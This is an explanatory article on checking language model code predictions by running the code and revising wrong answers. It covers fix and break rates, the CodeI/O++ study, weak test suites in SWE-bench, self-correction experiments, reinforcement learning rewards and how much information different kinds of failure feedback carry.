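# Checking language model predictions by running code and revising them: what each turn corrects and why later turns correct less

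## How running code checks a model's prediction

Many of a large language model's answers are slow or expensive to verify. Answers about code are easier to check because a computer can run the code. If a model predicts that a function returns 4 for some input, running the function shows whether the prediction is right, usually in a fraction of a second. If it is wrong, the surrounding software can give the model the actual result and prompt it for another answer. Researchers use this procedure to measure how well models follow a program's logic and to produce training data. Coding assistants use it to repair programs they have written.

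A *prediction* is the answer a model gives. It may be the output of a program, an input that would produce a given output, or a program meant to pass a set of tests. An *execution check* runs code to decide whether the prediction is right, instead of asking a model to judge it.

### The loop and its measures

The model reads the task and makes a prediction. Software then runs the relevant code and compares the result with what the task requires. If they differ, the software reports the failure to the model, which revises its prediction. The report can range from the single word "wrong" to a full record of the run. The cycle repeats until a prediction passes or the model reaches the turn limit. The first answer is turn 0, and the first attempt to correct it is revision turn 1. Some papers call turns "passes" or start counting at one, so their "second pass" is revision turn 1.

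A turn's *fix rate* is the share of previously wrong answers that it makes right. Its *break rate* is the share of previously right answers that it makes wrong. *Current correctness* is the share of tasks whose latest answer is right, while *cumulative success* also counts tasks solved at any earlier turn, even if the latest answer is wrong. The invented counts below follow 100 tasks through two revisions in which the model reworks every answer, right or wrong.

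| | Turn 0 | Revision turn 1 | Revision turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong before the turn | – | 40 | 33 |
| Of these, right after it | – | 10 | 3 |
| Fix rate | – | 25% | 9% |
| Right before the turn | – | 60 | 67 |
| Of these, wrong after it | – | 3 | 5 |
| Break rate | – | 5% | 7% |
| Current correctness | 60% | 67% | 65% |
| Cumulative success | 60% | 70% | 73% |

The model had never solved the three tasks it fixes at revision turn 2, so cumulative success rises to 73%, while current correctness falls to 65%. The difference is eight tasks that the model solved and later broke. Someone with a reliable check can keep whichever version passed and get 73 right answers, rather than the 65 they would get by always keeping the latest version.

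A reliable check also makes the break rate zero, because a right answer passes and the loop stops before the model can change it. *A Training-Free Regeneration Paradigm* (2026) reports the same quantities as wrong-to-correct and correct-to-wrong flips. When a perfect check decided which answers to redo on a set of mathematics problems, every answer that was right at turn 0 stayed right.

### Outputs, inputs and written programs

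Although a computer can simply run a program, asking a model to predict the result tests whether the model can work through the code itself. *CRUXEval* (Gu, Rozière and colleagues, 2024) gave this test a standard form, with 800 Python functions of 3 to 13 lines, each with one input and the matching output, so that a model can predict either from the other. The best results came from GPT-4 with a chain of thought, meaning that it wrote out its reasoning before the answer. It got 75% of the inputs and 81% of the outputs right at the first attempt. Such tests have to keep the model away from the answer, so *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) disables tools, retrieval and code execution and gives the model only the source code and the input.

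Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *CODEI/O*, turned the two tasks into training data. They had the model DeepSeek-V2.5 write the reasoning and answers for about 3.5 million predictions on functions drawn from some 455,000 code files. In an extended version, CodeI/O++, they also had it revise the answers that failed.

Li and colleagues had already run every function on sampled inputs and stored the results, so checking a predicted output only requires comparing it with the stored result.

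The software checks each predicted input in a separate run. It feeds the input to the original function and compares the result with the target output. This doesn't require an inverse function that works backwards from output to input, and Li and colleagues considered a deterministic one impractical to obtain. Any input that produces the target output counts as correct, even if it differs from the one the researchers started from.

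Running a program on a predicted input can show that the prediction is right even when it differs from the stored input. *Evaluating Code Reasoning Abilities of Large Language Models Under Real-World Settings* (Liu, Ghazanfari and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a short program that reads two integers and prints a count. The stored input was "80 970", for which the program prints 80. Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 mini all answered "54 3". With that input, the program's first loop counts to 54 and its second adds 26, so it also prints 80. Comparing the inputs as text would have marked all four right answers wrong. Liu and colleagues found such cases more often in short, simple programs than in code from real projects, and more often when they let models reason at length.

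When the prediction is a program, the check runs it on a list of test inputs and compares each result with the expected output. It doesn't compare the program with a stored one, because two quite different programs can both be right. In *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025) write the tests as a set of pairs (X, Y) of inputs and expected outputs. The software runs program C on X, obtains Y′, and records a failure wherever Y′ differs from Y. If the program crashes, the software also has an error message to pass on. If it runs to the end but returns the wrong value, the result is an assertion failure. Passing every test shows that the program is right on those inputs, but how well this indicates that it is right on others depends on how well somebody chose the tests.

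### A worked example

Li and colleagues show both prediction tasks for one function, which finds the smallest number of coins that make up an amount. If the first coin in the list is larger than the amount, the function drops it. Otherwise it compares two options, which are to use the coin once and solve for the remaining amount, or to solve for the full amount without that coin. It returns the smaller number of coins. An amount of zero needs no coins, and a positive amount with no coins left in the list gives infinity.

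In the output task, the amount is 25 and the coins are 1, 4 and 7. The model tries each possible number of sevens. Three sevens make 21, and one 4 brings the total to 25, using four coins. With two, one or no sevens, the minimum is seven coins. The model predicts 4, which matches the stored output, so the prediction passes.

In the input task, the model is given only the output, 4, and must find an amount and a list of coins that produce it. It considers 8 with coins 1, 2 and 5 but rejects it because 5 + 2 + 1 takes only three coins. After rejecting two more candidates, it settles on 13 with the same coins, which takes 5 + 5 + 2 + 1. The software runs the function on that input and gets 4, so the prediction passes. An amount of 4 with 1 as the only coin value would also have passed, as would the output task's amount of 25 with coins 1, 4 and 7.

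The reasoning about one of the rejected candidates contains a mistake. For an amount of 6 with coins 1, 3 and 4, the printed reasoning gives 4 + 1 + 1 as the best solution, which uses three coins, but 3 + 3 uses only two. The mistake didn't affect the answer, because the task required four coins and the model would have rejected the candidate either way. But the execution check runs only the final answer and doesn't test the reasoning before it, so anyone who collects passing answers as examples of good reasoning will also collect this error.

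The verdict also doesn't measure how close a failed prediction was. Real programs often take structured objects as input, and one wrong field out of seven makes the whole prediction wrong. Liu and colleagues therefore added a partial score, the share of fields predicted correctly. Across their ten model configurations, input prediction averaged 46.9% under strict scoring and 69.3% under partial scoring. For output prediction the two averages were much closer, at 54.2% and 57.0%. A fix rate computed from strict verdicts doesn't count a revision that corrects five wrong fields but leaves a sixth wrong.

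### Conditions for a sound check

An execution check is reliable only if the code gives the same output each time it runs on the same input. A function that draws random numbers may not, so a right prediction can fail by chance. Li and colleagues left such functions out. They also stopped any run after five seconds and limited inputs and outputs to under 1,024 bytes in total, with fewer than 20 entries in lists and dictionaries and at most about 100 characters in strings. The size limits keep predictions within what a model can reasonably write out. The time limit is needed because a predicted input can send a program into a very long or endless loop, and the check can't run indefinitely to determine which.

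Because of such limits, the check tests an answer against the program as it runs, which can differ from the problem as people would state it. For example, an amount of 4,000 with coins of 1 and 1,000 needs only four coins, so it is a correct answer to "find an input that gives 4". But the coin function calls itself, and along one route it does so once for every unit of the amount. Python by default stops a program at around 1,000 nested calls, so the run would end in an error and the check would record a failure.

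Predicted and actual values are easy to compare when they are numbers, strings or lists. Li and colleagues required all inputs and outputs to be expressible in JSON, a plain text format for such data. But code from real projects also passes around custom objects, such as a web framework's form element with half a dozen settings. Printing such an object may show only its memory address, which is useless for comparison. Liu and colleagues break each object down, field by field, until only simple values remain. They leave out objects that refer back to themselves, because this process would never finish.

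The tasks also differ in how they can fail. Output prediction fails only when the model gives no usable answer or its answer differs from the stored value. Input prediction can also fail because the predicted input has the wrong argument names, crashes the function or makes it run out of time.

### Tests that pass wrong programs

For written programs, the weak point is the test suite. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The model must write a patch for each issue, and the benchmark runs the developers' own tests to check whether it works. In one issue, the patch has to pass a database password to another program, which accepts only text. The reference solution converts the password to text first. The original test uses the password "secret", which is already text, so 25 patches without the conversion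 passed, even though they would fail on a password stored as a number.

Yu and colleagues wrote stronger tests for about half of the issues and used them to recheck 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, all from the 30 highest-ranked systems. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the patches (19.8%). The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped from first place to fifth. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a similar gap in the same benchmark. The developers' test checks what a text-escaping function returns, but no test covers the dependent code that turns web addresses into links, so a patch that fixes the function but not the links passes.

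The rate of such false passes is less certain than the figure of one in five suggests. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites two earlier estimates for SWE-bench, 7.8% of passing patches from three systems and 12.75% in a manual analysis of patches from one older system. The studies used different patches and methods. Yu and colleagues used language models to write the stronger tests and to vote on whether a deliberately altered patch was still equivalent to the reference, so some of their rejections may be mistaken. They did guard against overly strict tests, such as those requiring the exact wording of an error message, and rewrote tests that rejected correct alternatives. Even the lowest of the three estimates matters when a revision turn corrects only a few percent of the remaining errors.

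Small benchmarks have the same problem. Chen and colleagues scored one set of GPT-4o programs on MBPP, a collection of basic Python problems, with the original tests and then with a suite about 35 times as large. The pass rate fell from 91.5% to 76.5%, so roughly one in six of the programs that had passed was wrong. In a revision loop, a false pass also ends the loop, so the model gets no chance to fix the wrong answer, and the task counts toward cumulative success.

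Programming contests and many benchmarks show contestants some of the tests and keep others hidden for the final score. A model can therefore revise its program until the visible tests pass and still fail the hidden ones. The final score is meaningful only if the hidden tests play no part in the revision. Chen and colleagues criticise an earlier method, Reflexion, because it evaluated programs with the hidden tests before revising them with tests the model had written. Using the hidden tests to choose which programs to repair ensures that revision never breaks a correct program, but a user without those tests could not do the same.

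When no tests exist, a model can write its own. *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging* (2025) describes two kinds of error this introduces. The test input may not trigger the bug, so faulty code passes, or the expected output may be wrong, so correct code fails and the model tries to fix it. The model may also overfit, changing the program to pass the one test it was shown and breaking it elsewhere.

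Tests with wrong expected outputs are most misleading on easy problems, where most programs are already right. Suppose a model writes programs for 100 tasks, gets 90 right, and writes a test with a wrong expected output for one task in five. Eighteen right programs then fail, against at most ten wrong ones, so a program that fails is more likely to be right than wrong. If only 30 programs were right, six right ones would fail, against up to 70 wrong ones. Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern. On the basic problems in HumanEval and MBPP, programs that failed the model's own tests were more often right than wrong, and models had difficulty improving their programs by revising them based on those tests. Revision showed more promise on the harder problems in LiveCodeBench.

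Even a correct check can mislead if telling the model it was wrong reveals the answer. One of the tasks that Li and colleagues print asks whether two jugs of 5 and 6 litres can measure exactly 7 litres, and the function returns True or False. A model that answers False and learns that it was wrong can simply switch to True, so its fix rate on such tasks would be close to 100% even if it didn't understand the problem. With four possible answers, a model that rules out its failed choice and guesses among the other three will be right a third of the time. Interpreting a fix rate therefore requires knowing how many answers were still possible. In a task like the coin problem, where the output could be any whole number, learning that one answer is wrong reveals far less.

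### Revision without a check

A simpler method is to have the model review its own answer without running code. In *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2023) divide the work among a model that answers, a critic that comments and a refiner that rewrites. They distinguish the model's own feedback from outside feedback, such as a code interpreter's error messages. The argument for self-feedback relies on the hypothesis, stated in the 2024 survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, that recognising an error is easier than avoiding it.

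In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) found that the models of the time struggled to correct their reasoning without external feedback, and sometimes made their answers worse when they tried. Other papers reported better results, but *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) notes that critics have traced some of these to correct labels that had leaked into the procedure.

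In July 2026, Tao, Friedland and colleagues used newer models and a better comparison in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* to test whether models improve by revising their answers. Five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, answered 709 four-choice mathematics questions. The researchers then showed each model its own answer and let it keep or change it. As a control, the models also answered the questions afresh without access to their earlier answers. Over ten repetitions, no model did significantly better by revising than by answering again, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did slightly worse. In a separate test, the accuracy of GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.2 fell by 0.4 and 1.1 percentage points respectively from the first answer to the first revision. Human annotators given the same instructions improved from 83% to 88% on average.

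On a second benchmark, about the order of events in time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.8% with self-revision and 53.0% without it. The paper's table marks this gain as statistically significant, although its text says there was no such gain. It is therefore too strong to claim that self-revision never helped, but this small exception doesn't show that it works as a general method.

Tao and colleagues explain the pattern in terms of information. The model produced its first answer from the question alone, so rereading that answer adds no information about the solution beyond what the question contained. A failed run does add information, because its result depends on how the code actually behaves. The argument is persuasive as a description of these models but less so as a theorem, because in output prediction the function and its input already determine the answer. A second look could in principle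 do some of the missing computation, though in these experiments it mostly did not.

On the mathematics questions, the models showed some ability to detect their mistakes, changing wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones. These changes did not raise accuracy, partly because the models often replaced a wrong answer with another wrong one. Right answers were also far more common, so making even a small share of them wrong offset many of the corrections.

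To separate noticing an error from correcting it, Tao and colleagues then told each model only whether its answer was correct, which is the same information that the simplest execution check provides. DeepSeek-R1 corrected 41% of its wrong answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37%, somewhat above the 33% expected from guessing among the remaining choices. GPT-4o matched the guessing rate. Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B corrected only about 17%, apparently because they often repeated the answer they had just been told was wrong. All five models still scored higher than when they revised without this feedback, and much of the weaker models' gain came from leaving right answers unchanged.

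Tao and colleagues extended the mathematics test to as many as five revisions, but the extra revisions did not help. In each test, a model reread its own answer, compared two of its own answers, or read an answer from another model. Rereading its own answer did not help even at the first revision. The only clear gain came from reading a stronger model's answer, and it stopped after the first revision, even though the two models made different errors on about 30% of the questions.

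## Revising predicted inputs and outputs: the CodeI/O++ study

In the CodeI/O++ study, a second attempt corrected roughly one wrong prediction in ten. Li and colleagues wanted the revised answers as training data, so they also tested whether other models learned more from them than from the unrevised answers. Three of the four models they trained scored 0.5 to 0.9 points higher on average with the revised answers, and the fourth scored 0.1 points lower.

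### From code files to prediction tasks

Li and colleagues started with about 810,000 Python files. About 427,000 came from DeepSeek's in-house code collection. To exclude files that were too simple or too complex, they had a smaller model try to complete a function from each file and kept those it completed successfully 10% to 90% of the time. Another 369,000 came from Python-Edu, a collection of educational code from which they removed pure algorithms and code that involved little reasoning. The rest came from algorithm repositories, mathematics puzzles and programming-contest sites.

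Many of these files could not run on their own, so DeepSeek-V2.5 rewrote them as self-contained functions, each with a short problem statement, a description of the inputs and outputs, and a small program that generates random inputs. For example, one raw file held fragments of pseudo-code for computing a vehicle's speed and displacement from its acceleration readings. The rewritten version is a working function that takes lists of accelerations and times and returns lists of speeds and displacements.

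Each generated input and its stored output could supply two tasks, one predicting the output from the input and one predicting the input from the output. The approximately 455,000 files left after filtering yielded 3.52 million tasks, split about evenly between the two types.

For each task, DeepSeek-V2.5 received the problem statement, the function and either the input or the output, and had to predict the other by reasoning in ordinary language, without writing code. Li and colleagues could have generated the reasoning for output prediction mechanically from records of the code's runs, but decided against it because such text follows fixed templates and is less varied than free-form explanation.

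### What one revision corrected

About half of the answers were right at turn 0. When the model predicted a wrong output, it was told only that the answer was incorrect. When it predicted a wrong input, it was also told what output that input produced. If the code failed to run because of a format error, mismatched arguments or a crash, the feedback included the error.

Li and colleagues print one successful revision in full. The function takes a target and a list of numbers, and returns the length of the shortest unbroken run of numbers in the list that adds up to at least the target. The model had to find an input for which the function returns 4. It first proposed a target of 10 and the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, because 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 is 14. But 3 + 4 + 5 is 12, so the function returns 3, and the model received that number as feedback. After two unsuccessful ideas, the model kept the target and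 proposed the list 1, 3, 2, 2, 5, 1, in which 3 + 2 + 2 + 5 is 12. No three neighbouring numbers reach 10, so the function returns 4 and the prediction passes.

The revised answer is right, but the reasoning has the same gap as before. In both attempts, the model looked for four neighbouring numbers that reach the target and did not check whether three would be enough. The second list happens to satisfy the condition that the first one failed. This counts as a correction in a fix rate, although the model may not have understood its mistake.

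To build CodeI/O++, Li and colleagues joined the first answer, its feedback, the second answer and its feedback into one training text. If the first answer was right, the text is just that answer followed by "Success". If it was wrong, the fixed phrase "Let me check if I did it correctly" introduces the feedback. The text then reads as if one writer had noticed the mistake and corrected it, although running code identified the mistake. Li and colleagues kept every text, including those in which the second answer was also wrong.

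The main text of the paper gives a fix rate of about 10% at revision turn 1, while an appendix gives about 16% for inputs and 10% for outputs. These figures don't quite agree, since the overall rate should lie between the rates for inputs and outputs. The overall rate would be about 13% if inputs and outputs had equal numbers of wrong answers.

The costs below are based on the main text's rounded figures of 3.5 million tasks, half of them wrong at turn 0.

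| | Turn 0 | Revision turn 1 | Revision turn 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls to the model | 3.5 million | 1.75 million | about 1.6 million |
| Answers made right | 1.75 million | about 175,000 | far fewer |
| Share of tasks right afterwards | 50% | 55% | slightly above 55% |
| Calls per right answer gained | 2 | 10 | well over 10 |

If the first revision corrected 13% of the wrong predictions, it would take between seven and eight calls per correction and bring accuracy to 56.5%. Either way, a correction took several times as many calls as a right answer at turn 0, partly because the revision calls went only to tasks the model had already failed.

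Inputs may have been easier to correct because the feedback contained more information and because many inputs can produce the same output, so a new guess has more ways to be right. The study can't separate these effects, because the tasks and the feedback changed together. It also has no control in which DeepSeek-V2.5 retried the failed tasks from scratch, so some of the corrections may have been possible without feedback.

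Li and colleagues tried a second revision on the answers that were still wrong, but it corrected significantly fewer of them than the first, for both inputs and outputs. In the individual cases they examined, the model often repeated the same incorrect reasoning and added nothing useful. They therefore used only one revision for the main dataset, to save model calls and code runs. These rates are for DeepSeek-V2.5, a 2024 model, so they are better evidence of how the correction rate fell from one turn to the next than of how many errors a current model would fix.

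### What the corrections did for trained models

Li and colleagues trained four base models, first on CodeI/O or CodeI/O++ and then on 1.18 million general instructions and responses. They tested the models on 14 benchmarks covering science, mathematics, logic, common sense and code. The table shows the average scores.

| Base model | CodeI/O (no revision) | CodeI/O++ (one revision) | Difference |
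|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 57.2 | 57.7 | +0.5 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 51.2 | 52.1 | +0.9 |
| DeepSeek Coder v2 Lite 16B | 53.6 | 53.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60.9 | 61.5 | +0.6 |

Training on the prediction tasks raised scores more than revising the predictions did. The Qwen, LLaMA and DeepSeek models averaged 54.8, 49.3 and 51.6 when trained on general instructions alone, and adding the unrevised CodeI/O data raised those averages by 1.9 to 2.4 points.

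Li and colleagues' results are too mixed to support their claim that CodeI/O++ "systematically outperforms" CodeI/O "without trade-offs on individual tasks". The DeepSeek model's average fell slightly, and Qwen and LLaMA each scored lower on four of the 14 benchmarks. On GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions, both models lost more than 2.5 points, or about 12 questions each. LLaMA's average gain of 0.9 points would be about 0.5 without one test, a Chinese translation of nine reasoning tasks, where its score rose from 65.3 to 70.6.

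The gains are also hard to attribute to the corrections. Revision changed the final answer from wrong to right on only about 5% of the tasks. CodeI/O++ includes a verdict on every answer and a second attempt at every failed task, which makes the texts longer. The models might have learned from the corrected answers, the additional reasoning or the verdicts. A version with the verdicts but no second attempts would have helped to separate these explanations.

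Another test replaced the general instructions used in the second stage of training with the public Tulu-3 collection. Qwen still averaged higher with CodeI/O (50.0) than with no prediction training (48.1), but the revisions in CodeI/O++ no longer improved the score (49.7). Li and colleagues suggest that Tulu-3 covers fewer kinds of instruction, which may keep the model from making full use of what it learned.

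When the training data included a second revision, LLaMA improved slightly and Qwen got worse. On the project page, Li and colleagues call the effects of further revision turns "inconsistent". The second revision often repeated the faulty reasoning of the first, so much of the text it added was probably of little use for training.

### The value of failed attempts

Researchers usually use an execution check on training data to discard every answer that fails. Li and colleagues tested this on CodeI/O, using Qwen. Training on the full dataset, in which about half of the answers are wrong, gave an average score of 57.2. Discarding the wrong answers lowered it to 56.5. The smaller dataset could explain the drop, so they also trained on a random half of the original data, which included both right and wrong answers, and got 56.7.

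Most of the loss therefore came from having less data. Halving the dataset at random lowered the score by 0.5 points, and choosing only right answers lowered it by another 0.2. That 0.2-point difference is too small to show that wrong answers are better training material than right ones. But if wrong answers were seriously harmful, the set with only right answers should have scored higher than the random half, not lower.

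One likely reason is that filtering leaves a larger share of easy functions, because the model fails more often on hard ones. Li and colleagues describe this as a loss of diversity. A wrong answer can also contain many correct steps before the mistake. For example, the failed attempt to find a run of length 4 describes the function and adds up the numbers correctly.

Li and colleagues also tried replacing each wrong answer with just the correct value, without any reasoning. Scores rose on two benchmarks that measure output prediction but fell elsewhere, which lowered the average. They also trained a model to write the function from the problem statement, with no reasoning about particular inputs. It averaged 54.9, almost the same as a model that had skipped this stage of training. The benefit of CodeI/O seems to depend more on the written reasoning than on the code or the correctness of the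 final answers.

Per call, revising answers raised Qwen's average about as much as collecting answers to new tasks. Going from the random half to the full dataset took about 1.9 million more first answers and raised the average by 0.5 points. One round of revision took about 1.75 million calls and raised it by the same amount. The comparison is rough, since revision calls have longer prompts and new tasks need new functions or inputs.

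The choice of code had effects of a similar size. Leaving out the Python-Edu tasks removed nearly half of the total but lowered Qwen's average only from 57.2 to 57.0. Li and colleagues found that many of these tasks involve long decimal calculations and little high-level reasoning, and that models had difficulty learning from them. They released trained models but only the Python-Edu part of the data, so other researchers can't fully repeat the comparisons that use the in-house code.

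The general gains may have come from imitating a stronger model, whatever the task. To test this, Li and colleagues had DeepSeek-V2.5 write new answers for WebInstruct, a large set of questions from many fields. Training on those answers worked better than training on the original WebInstruct answers for both Qwen and LLaMA, but not as well as training on CodeI/O. Li and colleagues also searched for test questions that shared a run of 13 words with the training data. Two benchmarks had noticeable overlap, and the gains on them were about the same without the overlapping questions.

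### Two rounds of revision without running code

In *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?*, Maveli, Vergari and Cohen (2026) had a model revise similar predictions without giving it any result from running code. Their benchmark uses four compression algorithms, which encode a string so that another program can recover it exactly. The simplest, run-length encoding, turns "aaabbbcc" into "a3b3c2". The model has to predict the encoded form from the string, and the string from the encoded form. In half of the tasks, it sees only the function for the opposite direction and must work out the inverse itself.

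These tasks are much harder than those in CodeI/O. The strongest model tested, QwQ-32B, got between 26% and 37% of the run-length tasks exactly right, depending on the direction and on which function it was given. On Huffman coding, which gives frequent characters shorter codes, it got at most 5% right.

Maveli and colleagues then had QwQ-32B revise its answers in up to two rounds. In each round the model listed problems with its draft and chose whether to keep or revise it. If it chose to revise, it rewrote the draft based on those criticisms. The model wasn't told the correct answer or whether its draft was wrong. But the software compared each draft with the stored answer and stopped as soon as they matched, which kept the break rate at zero.

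In Maveli and colleagues' study, the first round brought modest gains and later rounds brought less. They attribute this plateau to the limits of the model's reasoning without outside supervision or results from running code. Such results don't necessarily remove the plateau. In the CodeI/O++ study, DeepSeek-V2.5 received them, including the code's actual output for each wrong input that ran, and its second revision still corrected far fewer answers than its first. The two studies used different models and tasks, however, so comparing them can't show how much the feedback helped.

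The design of the revision step may also have contributed to the plateau. Under the rewriting instructions, the model had to give only the improved answer, with no analysis. Revisions were also limited to 1,024 tokens, compared with up to 16,384 for the original answers. Compression requires the model to track a changing state through a whole string, which is difficult without room to write out the steps. A model that had made a mistake halfway through had little opportunity to redo the calculation.

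The published revision results cover only part of the data for one algorithm, arithmetic coding, which represents a string as a single number between 0 and 1. Each character narrows the range containing that number. The scoring accepted any number within 0.001 of the right one. On some strings, a model could come that close by handling the first several characters correctly and getting the rest wrong. Some of the gains on tasks with numeric answers may therefore come from incomplete solutions.

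Maveli and colleagues also fine-tuned QwQ-32B on written reasoning that a model produced from records of the reference programs running. The share of arithmetic encoding tasks that QwQ-32B solved in at least one of five attempts rose from 28% to 70% or 79%, depending on how much randomness the settings allowed. These percentages are uncertain because several match fractions such as 11 out of 14 and 11 out of 13, which suggests very small test sets. The trained model still did not reach high accuracy on all four tasks at once.

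### Training by reinforcement learning

CodeI/O uses supervised training, in which a model learns to reproduce text that another model has written. Later work often adds reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and a score from the execution check determines which of them become more likely. A wrong answer gets a low score, which makes similar answers less likely in future, but the model gets no turn to revise it.

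Tang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *CodeReasoner*, first examined 50 CRUXEval tasks on which Qwen2.5-7B Instruct had predicted the wrong output. In 47 of them, the model had understood the program but made a mistake when simulating it step by step. In one task, the function replaces certain letters in a string for as long as the string contains an "a", so it should leave the input "biec" unchanged. The model described the loop correctly, but then treated "biec" as containing an "a" and changed it to "boic". The replacement was also wrong, because the function's table would have turned "biec" into "boac".

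Tang and colleagues argue that earlier training sets give too little practice in this kind of simulation. They find that the code often looks realistic but is largely boilerplate, such as short functions that only store or return a value. Their printed example comes from the training data of SemCoder, an earlier project, not CodeI/O. The criticism may still apply to CodeI/O, which also draws on code from real files, but the example doesn't show that it does. Tang and colleagues also describe both projects as filtering out wrong reasoning, but Li and colleagues tested such filtering for CodeI/O and decided against it.

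Their alternative is a set of short programs built around Python's basic types, such as strings, lists and dictionaries. The generator goes through the methods of each type and varies the number of nested calls, loops and conditions. A model first learns from a stronger model's reasoning about these programs. It then trains with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method in which it writes several answers to the same task and learns to favour those that score above their average. Tang and colleagues added this second stage partly because supervised training alone had made the reasoning too long and repetitive. A 14-billion-parameter model trained in both stages outperformed GPT-4o on average across their benchmarks.

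Scoring only the final answer has a weakness that also affects revision, which is that flawed reasoning can end in a right answer. Qin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing the Code Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Consistency-based Reinforcement Learning*, address it with a method called CodeThinker. The model divides a program into blocks and writes down the values of the variables after each one. The software compares these values with those from an actual run and gives credit only up to the first mistake:

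process reward = 2 × (weight of the blocks before the first mistake) ÷ (weight of all blocks)

Blocks with more branches and loops have greater weight. A correct final answer earns another 2 points, but only if every block is correct. If a program has three blocks of equal weight and the model makes a mistake in the second, the model receives 2 × 1/3, or about 0.67 out of a possible 4 points, even if its final answer is right. It would receive full marks if only the final answer were scored.

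CodeThinker also uses the check while the model is still writing. For half of the answers in each training group, the software scores the partial answers after every block and continues only from those with the highest score. If at least one partial answer is still correct, the software drops those that have gone wrong. This avoids generating the rest of an answer that has already failed, which a revision loop can't do if it checks only finished answers.

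Qin and colleagues compared several training methods on output prediction, using Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct and averaging scores over three benchmarks. One method, ExecVerify, rewards the model for answering questions about what happens while the code runs, as well as for the final output.

| Method | Type of training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, shown one example | None | 70.4% |
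| CodeI/O | Supervised | 73.3% |
| SemCoder | Supervised | 73.4% |
| ExecVerify | Reinforcement learning | 77.4% |
| CodeReasoner | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 79.2% |
| CodeThinker | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 82.6% |

All three methods with reinforcement learning did better than the two without it. On CRUXEval, CodeI/O scored 68.4%, no improvement on the original model's 68.7%, while CodeThinker scored 76.9%. However, CodeI/O here means supervised training on output prediction, not on the CodeI/O++ dataset with its revised answers, so the comparison doesn't test whether revision and reinforcement learning would work well together. The comparison also measures accuracy at turn 0, so it doesn't show whether the better-trained models would correct a larger share of their remaining errors.

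CodeThinker's own training set is small, with 9,142 tasks from 651 functions, all based on problems from the programming site LeetCode. The gains still extended beyond Python. Without further training, accuracy rose by an average of 5.3 percentage points on mathematics benchmarks and 3.1 points on code prediction across 17 programming languages.

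## What the model is told after a failed check

The CodeI/O++ study couldn't separate the effect of more detailed feedback from the differences between its two tasks. When other researchers kept the tasks the same and changed only the feedback, they found that telling a model only that its code was wrong worked surprisingly well. More detail helped mainly when the model couldn't easily work it out from the code.

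### One fault at five levels of feedback

The program below should find the position where a number x belongs in a sorted list. It is a shortened version of an example that *Towards Effectively Leveraging Execution Traces for Program Repair with Code LLMs* (Haque, Babkin and colleagues, 2025) prints with its failure message and trace.

```python
def search(x, seq):
    def helper(i):
        if i == len(seq) or x <= seq[i]:
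            return i
        return helper(i + 1)
```

The inner function `helper` does the searching, and `search` should end with `return helper(0)`. That line is missing, so `search` defines `helper` and then returns None, as any Python function does when it ends without a return statement. The test searches for 42 in the list −5, 1, 3, 5, 7, 10 and expects 6, the position after the last number when counting from zero.

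| Feedback | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Verdict | The code is wrong |
| Expected and actual result | Expected 6, got None |
| Error message | An assertion failure, with the line of the test that found it |
| Execution trace | x is 42, seq is the list, helper becomes a function, search returns None |
| Written diagnosis | search never calls helper, so add `return helper(0)` at the end |

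The actual result is a strong clue, because None suggests a missing return statement. The error message adds little, since the line it identifies is in the test and not in the program. It would have been more useful if the program had crashed. For example, if the last line had been `return helpr(0)`, Python would have stopped with a name error giving the line and the misspelled name. The trace confirms that nothing inside `helper` ran. Only the diagnosis includes the repair, but a person or a model has to write the diagnosis, so it can be wrong in a way that a record of the run can't.

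Other faults are harder to identify from the result alone. Suppose the program includes the missing line but uses `<` instead of `<=` in the comparison. A search for 5 then returns 4 instead of 3. The program would also return 4 if the comparison were right but the next line were `return i + 1`. The traces differ because the search continues to position 4 with the first fault, but stops at position 3 and adds one with the second.

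### How much a failed check can reveal

*On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures* (Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) measures such differences in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely, so it halves the number of possibilities. Finding one faulty line among 32 equally likely ones takes five bits, because halving 32 five times leaves one.

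If L is the faulty line and o is the feedback, the information that o gives about L is

I(L; o) = H(L) − H(L | o)

where H(L) is the uncertainty about the line before the feedback and H(L | o) is the average uncertainty left after it. Adnan and Kuhn then rank three kinds of feedback on the same run:

I(L; verdict) ≤ I(L; returned value) ≤ I(L; trace)

The trace ends with the returned value, and comparing that value with the expected one gives the verdict. Each step from trace to value to verdict can lose information about the fault but can't add any. The verdict has only two possible values, so it provides at most one bit.

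In practice, a pass/fail result often provides far less than one bit of information. If there are 1,000 equally likely edits and only one is right, identifying it takes about 10 bits. Testing one edit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, which provides all 10 bits. A failure rules out only that edit and provides about 0.0014 bits. The average is about 0.011 bits per test. A model that tested edits one by one would need about 500 tests on average, while ten yes-or-no questions that each halved the possibilities would be enough.

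These figures assume that all the edits are equally likely. A model that has read the code may assign one edit a 50% chance of being right, and testing that edit yields a full bit of information. Adnan and Kuhn accept that verdicts can eventually lead to the right repair, but most of the guidance then has to come from the model's own expectations or from the structure of the edit.

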